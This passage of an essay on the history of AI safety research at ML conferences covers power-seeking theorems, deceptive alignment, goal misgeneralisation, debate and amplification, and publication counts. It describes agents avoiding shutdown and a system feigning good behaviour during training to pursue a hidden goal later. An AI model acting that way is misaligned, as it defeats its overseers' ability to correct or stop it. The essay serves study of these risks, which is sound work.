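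If so, the impact statement also helped the authors respond to reviewers. NeurIPS required a discussion of consequences at the end of the paper, and the authors had used it to describe a present-day harm. When a reviewer called the work unrealistic, they could respond by moving that discussion to the front.

The revised paper also kept the long-term concern. Directly after the passage on recommendation, the introduction reports an argument from AI safety researchers that the harms will grow if AI gets better at optimising objectives but people do not get better at avoiding or correcting mistakes in them. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the CIRL paper. It does not mention extinction or loss of control, and a reader would have to know Bostrom's book to see how large a harm the authors might have had in mind. It is unknown whether the submission was more explicit.

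The published paper shows other signs of review that are unrelated to near-term or long-term risk. One reviewer had disputed the claim that the paper identified a scenario where interaction with people was "necessary", and the published abstract calls it "desirable". The related work section cites the research on preference learning that two reviewers had asked for. The authors only partly kept their promise to simplify the mathematics, which had led one reviewer to raise their score to 7. They use linear utility in the recommendation example, but the theorems remain general and their proofs are in the supplementary material. They more fully kept the promise that had won over the other reviewer, who was sceptical of general-purpose AI.

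This is the most direct evidence so far that a near-term example could help a paper with a reviewer, but the example's effect on the outcome is uncertain. The sceptical reviewer stated neither the original score nor the new one, and the meta-reviewer described the reviews as mostly positive. Turner and colleagues' SafeLife paper, reviewed at the same conference that year, also mentions harmful future AI systems in its published introduction, and none of its reviewers objected to the premise. How much such language counted against a paper may have depended on who reviewed it.

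The result also applies outside recommendation systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that consider reducing the risk from a badly specified objective by limiting how strongly an AI system optimises.

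## 2016–2021: Arguments that stayed outside the proceedings or entered late

Reviewers received *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and disagreed about its argument. Other arguments that mattered to people worried about long-term risk were largely missing from the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR proceedings before 2021. These concerned agents that seek power, systems that acquire goals nobody intended, and ways for people to supervise AI whose work they cannot judge. An argument could be missing because reviewers rejected it or because nobody submitted it. There is good evidence of an unsuccessful submission only for the work on power-seeking.

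### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Bostrom and Omohundro had argued for instrumental convergence in words. Alexander Turner, who also developed attainable utility preservation, looked for a mathematical version while at Oregon State University. Turner explained the result on the online forum LessWrong in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, using an agent with a few simple choices:

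- At the start, it can take some candy or wait.
- If it waits, it can then take chocolate or hug a friend.
- Candy, chocolate and the hug are final. The agent stays where it is and receives the same reward at every later step.

Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the discount factor γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, so candy and waiting are equally likely to be the better choice. If γ is close to 1, nearly all the reward comes from the final state. Each of the three final states is equally likely to be the best, and the agent can reach two of them only by waiting. Waiting is therefore optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

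Suppose the candy represents being switched off, and waiting leads to ten final states instead of two. Shutdown is then the best outcome for only one in eleven reward functions. For the rest, avoiding shutdown is optimal, even though nobody designed them to reward survival.

The preprint by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defines the power of a state *s* as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions *R*:

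POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can get from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in, and the fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. In the example, candy has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. Waiting leads to a state with a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

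An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the preprint's counterexamples, an agent chooses between a state with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3, and going to the state with more power is optimal only a third of the time. The theorems therefore apply to environments with a particular structure. Roughly, one action tends to be optimal if the futures it allows include a copy, with the states relabelled, of the futures the other action allows.

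Early versions assumed that every state draws its reward independently from the same distribution, which is unrealistic for most tasks. Later versions start from any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. If the three final states are worth 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign those values. Candy gets the 3 in two of them, so a far-sighted agent should wait in the other four. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

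### From the preprint to NeurIPS 2021

The preprint was originally called *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. Turner's forum post at first made the same claim without conditions, partly because Turner had misinterpreted one of the results. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out the error, and Turner corrected the post.

The June 2020 version has a broader impact section, which NeurIPS required that year. In a later comment under the post, Turner reported "two extremely positive NeurIPS reviews" and a very negative one that had identified "real shortcomings", which the authors had since fixed. Turner did not mention the decision, but expected the paper to do well at ICML or NeurIPS "this year", so the earlier submission had evidently failed. It is unclear what the shortcomings were, or whether the negative reviewer also disliked the subject. But Turner accepted the criticism,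 so the rejection is weak evidence of prejudice against work on long-term risk.

NeurIPS accepted the paper the following year. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021), the published version, refers to policies instead of agents in its title, which is more precise because the theorems are about optimal policies. The abstract also became more neutral. The 2020 version warned that agents might prevent people from deactivating and correcting them. The published abstract describes a disagreement among researchers about whether intelligent agents would seek power, and presents the theorems as a way to "clarify this discussion". It mentions shutdown only as something that can happen to the agent in many environments.

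Turner and colleagues also narrowed a claim about resources. In an early version, they presented a theorem that optimal far-sighted agents usually acquire resources, but in a later one they only conjectured that such agents tend to do so at the expense of other agents.

The revised preprint, which thanks anonymous reviewers, keeps the long-term concern. Its first sentence cites Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell, and its second says that power-seeking agents "might gain power over humans". It then gives Marvin Minsky's example of an agent that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources to prove a mathematical theorem. In June 2020 the impact section said, "We do not foresee a negative impact," but the later version says that the theory could help someone build agents "which disempower humans".

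A reader of the forum post noticed that the same mathematics could support a more reassuring paper. If optimal agents tend to keep their options open, one could conclude that they will avoid irreversible changes. The reader suspected that people with different opinions about AI risk would draw different conclusions from the theorems alone. Turner replied that an agent in a branching environment keeps its options open only for a while and has used them up by the time it reaches a final state. The reader answered that such an agent has no way to avoid irreversible decisions, and that the result might be different if it did.

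### What the theorems leave open

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the theorems do not support fears of catastrophe, because those fears depend on the much stronger claim that many kinds of agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Likewise, an agent can find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

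Thorstad points out that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. In them, power means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales would also seek power in this sense.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there are ten final states outside Dreamland and a hundred inside it, the best one is inside for 100 out of every 110 reward functions. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go to Dreamland voluntarily. Either the danger is easy to fix this way, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

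Another objection concerns the reassigned rewards. Someone who values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped. But upbringing and moral learning made that swap unlikely, so the person is not just lucky not to be a robber. Thorstad thinks training could similarly make a capable AI system unlikely to prefer disempowering people to being shut down.

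Dreamland is a serious problem for using the theorems to forecast, because their result depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. Turner partly acknowledged this by limiting the post's conclusion about shutdown to models that represent deactivation as a single state. The argument about upbringing is less decisive, because it assumes that training will instil roughly the right values, which people worried about misalignment doubt. Later theorems count only the goals consistent with an agent's training rewards. They still predict that the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation, but they assume that it learns one of those goals.

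Turner eventually became a critic as well, and in a note added to the forum post in May 2023 called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems describe agents that maximise a reward function, which Turner now thinks misrepresents how training works. The reward determines how strongly each experience changes the network, and the trained system need not have reward as its goal.

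Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimality in a 2022 NeurIPS paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. It covers decision procedures, including ones far from optimal, that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. Its abstract opens with the warning that if capable AI agents generally have incentives to seek power, they will pose "enormous risks". By then, a paper could evidently state the long-term concern in the first sentence of its abstract and still get into NeurIPS.

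### Goals that a system learns by mistake

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a preprint by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, also examined the difference between a system's reward and its goal. Training searches for network settings that score well on an objective. Hubinger and colleagues argued that it might find a network that runs its own search in pursuit of its own objective. They called such a network a "mesa-optimiser". They compared this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care about many other things.

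A learned objective can produce the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour later. Making the learned objective match the training objective is the problem of "inner alignment". Most of the conference papers on value alignment were about a separate problem, "outer alignment", which is choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Even a perfect reward function would not guarantee inner alignment.

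The preprint's most worrying case is "deceptive alignment". Suppose a system has a goal its designers do not share, and expects ten more rounds of training followed by a thousand rounds of use. Training will change the goal if the system pursues it now, so the system behaves well for ten rounds in order to pursue it for the next thousand. Its designers would see only good behaviour until training ended. To reason like this, the system must have a goal that depends on what happens in later rounds, understand that training could alter that goal, and expect training to end.

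Hubinger and colleagues had no example of a trained network that did this. They published the argument as a preprint and as a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. There is no public sign that they submitted it to a machine learning conference. It was long and conceptual, with no theorems or experiments, so it would have been hard to fit into eight pages and hard for reviewers to assess on the usual criteria.

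Part of the argument appeared at ICML in 2022 in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch, David Krueger and colleagues. Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

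The reward function in this CoinRun experiment was correct, since the agent earned reward only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same behaviour on every training level, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one was intended. In the new levels, the agent was still competent but used its abilities for the wrong purpose, unlike a robot that falls over because it can't walk on an unfamiliar floor. Putting the coin in a random place on even a small share of the training levels made the agent's mistake much less common.

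The ICML paper confirmed the part of the 2019 argument that researchers could test by moving a coin. This test did not require showing that the agent was carrying out an internal search or that it understood its training. Deceptive alignment requires a system that can reason about its own training, so it was much harder to test experimentally with the small agents of the time.

Thorstad doubts that such failures will grow into catastrophes. In another experiment in the ICML paper, an agent learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. Thorstad argues that language models are unlikely to make mistakes like this because they have learned from so much human writing. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o answered that it would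 not and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify what people would object to, but it is little evidence about deceptive alignment, because a deceptive system would give the same answer.

Turner has criticised the case for deception on different grounds. Some researchers reason that training will probably produce a deceptive system, because a great many goals would lead a system to pretend to comply during training, while few goals are the ones its designers want. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner replies that the same reasoning would also predict that neural networks cannot generalise, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new examples than fit the data and work on them. Yet a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems learned to solve others. The reply undermines the counting argument but does not show that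 deception is unlikely, since a system could become deceptive for other reasons. Turner also regretted having spent thousands of hours on the power-seeking theorems.

### Supervising work that people cannot judge

Learning from human preferences works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad. Two 2018 OpenAI preprints proposed ways around this limit, and both had Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei among their authors.

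*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, describes a method called iterated amplification. A person who can't answer a hard question may still be able to divide it into easier ones. The person gives these to copies of an AI model and combines their answers, and the model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself. The improved model lets the person take on harder questions in the next round. If each question divides into two, ten rounds correspond to a problem with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 small parts, although the person never handles more than two at a time. The experiments used a simple program in place of the person and covered five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. They showed that a model could learn this way when a problem divides neatly, but left open whether people can divide questions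 about, say, economic policy without losing something important, and whether small errors would accumulate over many rounds.

In the preprint *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides who wins. If one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that a faster passport service exists. The person needs to judge only the last point in dispute. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. By analogy with complexity theory, they showed that a judge with limited computing time could settle a much larger class of problems by watching an ideal debate than by checking a single answer (PSPACE instead of NP). They also ran an experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a classifier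 that saw only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. This judge could rely on every pixel being real, whereas a human judge might be persuaded by a well-argued lie.

The abstracts of the 2018 papers "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" and "AI safety via debate" do not mention extinction or loss of control. The first begins with objectives that are hard to specify, and the second with making AI useful for difficult real-world tasks. Both subjects were acceptable at NeurIPS, where Paul Christiano, a coauthor of both papers, had published on human preferences a year earlier. The two papers remained preprints, but without a record of submission, their absence from the proceedings does not show that they were rejected. Researchers later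 tested related methods on much stronger models.

### A research agenda about extinction

In June 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger posted *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a preprint of more than a hundred pages. They wrote in the preface that existential risk from AI was "not a topic explicitly discussed at length in any technical research agenda" known to them. Their list of earlier agendas includes *Concrete Problems*, the priorities by Russell and colleagues, and one from MIRI with superintelligence in its title. People had written technical agendas because of existential risk, and some of those agendas discussed losing control of AI, but Critch and Krueger knew of none that discussed extinction itself at length.

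They suggested four reasons for this. Existential safety involves so many people, present and future, that it is a difficult goal for any single researcher. Computer scientists were not used to writing about the harm their work might do. Most relevant research also applied to smaller problems of safety and ethics, so authors tended to explain it through those "for the sake of concreteness". Finally, existential risk from AI had become a popular science fiction theme, which deterred some academics.

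The last of these reasons suggests that fear for one's reputation could have kept some of this work from being written at all, and none of them is that conferences had rejected it. The preference for concrete examples matches Amodei's comments about *Concrete Problems* and the opening of Krueger's own preprint on recommendation systems. Critch and Krueger considered the overlap with present-day problems "a feature, not a bug", because it could lead to useful collaborations. But they warned that a technique that works on existing AI and fails on more powerful systems could create a "false sense of security".

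*ARCHES*, by Critch and Krueger, examines 29 research directions. For each one, it gives a scenario that explains why the research might matter for human survival and discusses how the research could do harm. Many of the directions, such as interpretability and preference learning, were already common subjects at machine learning conferences, but conference papers on them usually did not give human survival as a motivation.

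"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (Critch and Krueger, 2020) does not make its case depend on superintelligence. It defines a "prepotent" AI technology as one that would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has, and that people could not stop once it was deployed. A technology could meet this definition without matching people at every task. The definition answers the objection that general-purpose AI may never exist, which a NeurIPS reviewer raised against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that same year.

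### Forums as shelter and as bubble

By 2020, people worried about long-term risk had their own places to publish. Krueger later asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at machine learning venues. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the online AI publication Transformer, reports that Krueger tended to hear three answers: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. These answers suggest that much of the missing work was never submitted, but they are less useful for showing what would have happened if it had been. Krueger also told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

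Transformer describes discussion on the forums as detailed, quick and in good faith, to a degree that is rare in traditional venues. An author could write at any length and assume readers already took the subject seriously. In 2019 no experiment supported the argument about deceptive alignment, but people on the forums could still examine it and build on it, while conference reviewers would probably have asked for results first.

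Critics think the same conditions protected weak ideas. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions as mutually reinforcing parts of one community, in which moral convictions and claims to knowledge have merged. The publication Transformer adds that newcomers to interpretability research have reinvented existing methods because they do not engage with academic venues, and that LessWrong has endorsed unsubstantiated claims about how AI systems would reason. Researchers must earn existing members' trust to join the Alignment Forum, even if they work on alignment professionally. Transformer is not a hostile outsider, since its main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety research.

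The discussion of Turner's theorems gives some support to both accounts. Kosoy and Shah caught an overstatement in the original post. John Wentworth objected, and Turner agreed, that the model treats the world as a single undivided state, which makes it hard to say what a "resource" is or how several agents might compete for one. Before NeurIPS accepted the paper, another forum reader warned against citing it as a formal proof of a core argument about alignment. Some of these criticisms anticipated what Thorstad later published.

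This criticism could improve an argument, but it came mostly from people who already thought the problem was important, so Turner still needed a conference to reach people who doubted that. Turner did not plan to send the arguments to Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, until they had passed peer review. Another commenter thought the rest of the AI field had been hard to interest because there was nothing rigorous to build on or criticise.

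## What paper counts and citations show

Before 2021, the main machine learning conferences accepted very few papers recognisable from their abstracts as AI safety research. A 2026 classification of the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 found 9 safety papers from 2019 and 26 from 2020.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
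| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

### What titles and abstracts leave out

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

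The model's input did not include introductions or impact statements, where most of the authors in this history mentioned long-term risk. The model might still count one of their papers because of its subject, but it could not distinguish that paper from similar work by people with no concern about long-term risk. The count therefore measures how often conferences accepted papers on certain subjects, and is weak evidence of why authors chose those subjects.

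The early figures are also so small that a few classification errors could change them greatly. If the model had wrongly excluded 1% of the other 2,692 papers from 2019, the correct total of safety papers would be 36 instead of 9. Such errors could partly explain the rise from 9 to 26, but not the rise to 999 unless the model's error rate changed greatly, because wrongly counting 8% of papers would have produced more than 200 in 2019.

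Over the whole period, the largest subject was interpretability (the study of how models work internally), with 657 papers. Alignment training had 457, adversarial robustness 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) 286. Far fewer papers covered subjects closer to the fear of losing control, with 34 on scheming and deception, 27 on the theory of idealised agents, and 9 on control, which aims to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI system can do. From 2020 to 2022 the largest subject was adversarial robustness, which authors had often justified by the threat of human attackers.

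In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to an organisation or funder known for safety work. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available were. Even allowing for some missed affiliations, most of the later growth came from researchers outside those organisations.

### Similar totals, different subjects

In *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, Silva (2026) used a similar method on 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. These included ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and conferences on language processing and AI ethics. Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5%), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

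These shares are close to those in the table, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two projects had used different methods. Both relied on DeepSeek models, used only titles and abstracts, and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes, so an error in that approach would affect both.

Silva defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. After a first screening, Silva used a more detailed prompt to score how central safety was to each paper, with 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to others and 3 for the main goal. Removing the papers that scored 1 reduced the 3,172 candidates to 2,182.

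This score comes closest to measuring framing, and it was also the hardest label to apply consistently. When a second language model repeated the task on a sample, the two agreed on whether a paper should stay in 85% of cases. But most papers stayed in, so the models would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

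Silva reports a κ of 0.46, which is only moderate agreement. It implies a chance agreement of about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46. One of the researchers then checked the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's own model on 29.

The two classifications differ on the main subjects of early safety papers. In Silva's data, 56% of the 2020 papers were about interpretability and related ways of understanding models, and 18% were about the theory of idealised agents. Adversarial robustness was a minor subject, though it was the largest of those years in the other classification. This is probably mainly because Silva put attacks on narrow image classifiers under reliability instead of safety, although the choice of conferences also differed. The 56% represents only 19 of 34 papers, so a few borderline decisions could change these shares noticeably.

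Silva also recorded whether each abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, not counting general references to harmful content or catastrophic risk. About 11% of safety abstracts did, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and the safety figure hardly changed between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. Another 37% of safety abstracts described no harm at all. Those that described something going wrong tended to use words for what a model does, such as "attacks" and "jailbreak". *Concrete Problems* had likewise presented the subject in 2016 as faults in machine learning systems.

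*Whose Safety?* mainly examined whether safety research addressed harm to Black communities. None of the 2,182 safety papers named these communities in the abstract. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions usually class social bias as ethics rather than safety. A separate measure, based on vocabulary, avoids this problem. Of the 254 papers about race in any class, only three described the racial harm in terms of safety. Near-term examples could have brought racial discrimination under the heading of safety, but on this evidence they rarely did.

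### Wider definitions of safety

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety list included "power-seeking" and "existential risk", but also "testing" and "distributional shift". In a trial, the search caught 91% of known safety papers and wrongly flagged 41% of unrelated ones. They therefore used a language model to check whether each paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

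Roytburg and Miller then labelled each paper by the terms it matched. A paper that matched three safety terms and one ethics term, for example, scored 3/4 and counted as mixed. They counted 2,874 papers on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both.

Roytburg and Miller counted as safety any technical work to make advanced AI robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. Silva compared labels for the papers that appeared in both studies. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's screening classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The labels matched much more often for ethics, at 81%.

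Roytburg and Miller's study mainly examined who works with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The researchers concluded that safety and ethics form separate communities, connected by a few individuals. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But the figure was still 53% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this concentration would exist without any division between safety and ethics. About half the authors in the network also had a mixed record across the two fields.

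The safety side of the division they found includes work on both the robustness of present-day systems and existential risk, so the division also differs from one between long-term and near-term research.

Another way to find safety research is to follow citations. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups papers by their citation links. They looked for groups containing terms such as "safe exploration" and "reward learning", then read titles and abstracts to check whether each group concerned safety. A paper could therefore count without using any of the search terms, as long as it belonged to a group that concerned safety.

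Toner and Acharya identified eight groups of papers, with three on robustness (6,154 papers), two on interpretability (5,004) and three on reward learning (4,039). The largest group, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, and they wondered whether the topic's prestige had led researchers to neglect related problems. They had doubts about including reward learning because, although some researchers were worried about badly specified goals, much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

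There is no accepted definition of AI safety that could settle which of these counts is right. *How we define AI safety* describes how the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) wrote its own definition with CSET's analysts, who tested it by labelling articles. ETO trained a model to find articles that fit this very broad definition, and warns that the results are estimates. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023.

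| Count | Papers searched | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 classification | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed | 2.8%, or 3.4% with mixed papers |
| Toner and Acharya | AI research worldwide, to about 2021 | 15,197 | Under 1% |
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |

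Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly than Silva but found a slightly smaller share of papers on safety alone. They left out ICML and NeurIPS for 2025, a year when safety research was common, and gave the language model only papers that matched at least one of their search terms.

None of these counts gives separate figures for conference papers from 2016 to 2018, when the first papers on value alignment and human preferences appeared. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three academic databases for work published between 1985 and 2019. They adjusted the search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant, but this cannot show how much relevant work the search missed. Fewer than half of the documents they found were conference papers.

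Juric and colleagues found a significant increase in research from 2015, driven mainly by interpretability. Reward hacking and interruptibility, which they considered more focused on long-term goals, received less attention. Their categories separated some of the most explicit statements of long-term risk from technical work. The search for "AI ethics" included "existential risk" together with "AI", and "superintelligence" together with "risk". A paper that used those words could therefore count as ethics, while a technical paper on the same danger might count as "safe exploration" or "value alignment".

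### Counting papers by motive

Once a method becomes widely used, the number of papers about it is a weaker guide to why researchers study it. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives a rough count of arXiv papers on RLHF, which rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to RLHF becoming standard practice instead of a safety topic. Someone who treated all 1,777 as evidence of concern about misaligned AI would greatly overestimate that concern.

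In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (December 2020), Riedel and Deibel instead tried to count papers by motive. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI advanced enough to change the world profoundly. They included a paper only if concern about the safety of such AI had directly motivated it, and left it out if someone would probably have written it anyway. A paper did not have to mention transformative AI, because they did not want to penalise authors who avoided the subject "for appearance reasons".

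One count includes 73 technical papers from 2019 and 50 from 2020 by organisations with a stated interest in the safety of transformative AI. Papers from elsewhere bring the totals to 92 and 82. The count covers preprints and journal articles as well as conference papers. Its totals fell between 2019 and 2020, while safety papers at the main conferences rose from 9 to 26 according to the 2026 classification.

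Both results can be right because they concern different sets of papers, but the fall may not be real. Riedel and Deibel suggested that they might have missed recent papers, that the pandemic might have slowed research, or that people might have been publishing more on blogs, but they found none of these explanations convincing and advised against drawing strong conclusions. Most of the fall was in conference papers. The number of blog posts in the database rose from 125 to 161, but the database covered blogs haphazardly.

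Informal writing was a large part of the field. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes a dataset with 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. A forum post usually takes less work than a paper, so the forum articles probably took less than three times as much total effort as the papers.

Judging motives is also difficult. In a comment under another copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of the compilers called papers by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks "very borderline". The compiler thought the papers would exist even if no research were motivated by transformative AI, but added that this might be wrong.

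Hendrycks was in fact concerned about existential risk. He and three co-authors, two of whom had worked on *Concrete Problems*, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academic readers. Hendrycks later explained that many of those readers "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of existential risk, and he covered many of the same research areas in a forum post that did discuss it. The paper is later than the ones the compiler was judging, but his explanation shows how someone relying on published text can mistake an author's motive. It is also unusually direct evidence that researchers left the subject out because of their audience.

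### Which works the papers cited

Citations are another sign of where authors placed their work. The table uses ten conference papers from 2016 to 2020 to test whether *Concrete Problems*, written by machine learning researchers for their colleagues, gradually replaced Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the work to cite. It covers only citations in passages that mention long-term risk, misaligned objectives or a related technical failure.

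| Paper | Works cited | Subject of the citation | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* (UAI 2016) | Bostrom, Omohundro | Superintelligent agents resisting shutdown | Introduction, after the main results |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (NIPS 2016) | Bostrom | Long-term implications of value alignment | Introduction |
| *The Off-Switch Game* (IJCAI 2017) | Omohundro, Russell | Self-preservation | Introduction |
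| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (NIPS 2017) | Bostrom, Russell, *Concrete Problems* | Misaligned objectives | Introduction, second paragraph |
| *Inverse Reward Design* (NIPS 2017) | *Concrete Problems* | The term "negative side effect" | Introduction |
| *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* (ICML 2018) | Bostrom, the CIRL paper | Aligning robots with their users | First sentence |
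| *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (NeurIPS 2018) | *Concrete Problems* | Reward hacking | Discussion |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (NeurIPS 2020) | None | Long-term concerns | End of the introduction |
| *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (NeurIPS 2020) | Bostrom, Russell | Future AI that changes the world for the worse | Introduction |
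| *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) | Bostrom, the CIRL paper | Harm that grows with capability | Introduction |

The sample does not show a move from the book to the preprint. Six of the ten papers cite Bostrom's book, including two of the three from 2020. Three cite *Concrete Problems*, all from 2017 and 2018. The two papers from 2016 are not evidence of a preference, because *Concrete Problems* came out only in June of that year, which left little time to cite it.

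Authors seem to have used the two works for different purposes, usually citing Bostrom for a distant or general danger and *Concrete Problems* for a technical failure such as reward hacking. Only the 2017 paper on human preferences cited both for the same concern. A clearer change came by 2018, when authors could cite a peer-reviewed conference paper, the one on CIRL, alongside Bostrom's book.

Ten papers chosen by hand cannot represent the field. Five came from Berkeley, so the table partly reflects the habits of one group. The papers may also cite *Concrete Problems* elsewhere in their text for other reasons.

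Riedel and Deibel collected a larger set of citation counts, covering nearly all the papers in their database, but their software could not determine when the citations were made, so the totals cannot show a change over time. They also warned that papers on the borderline of their subject, such as those related to self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate the rankings.

Toner and Acharya found an additional group of 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI, about 41% of them relevant to safety. The group's most cited work by far was Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Concrete Problems* came second, ahead of *Superintelligence*, although it was published two years later. The citations were counted at only one point in time, and the group also includes philosophy and futurism. The ranking is compatible with what the ten papers suggest, since many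 researchers can cite *Concrete Problems* for reward hacking or side effects, giving it more citations overall, and still cite *Superintelligence* when they discuss long-term risk.

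## After 2020: Which research agendas grew from the accepted framings

By the end of 2020, NeurIPS had accepted papers on robustness, side effects and learning from human preferences. But a motive that reviewers tolerated was not enough to make a subject grow. Robustness, already a large subject, became part of a new agenda that linked it to existential risk. Preference learning became a way to turn language models into products. Penalties for side effects, which reviewers had praised in 2020, were not used to train those products.

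### From Atari games to customers' instructions

OpenAI's GPT-3 was hard to use because it only continued text. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes how a user could get a translation by typing a list of English fruit names with their French equivalents and ending it with "Apple". The model would then probably supply "Pomme".

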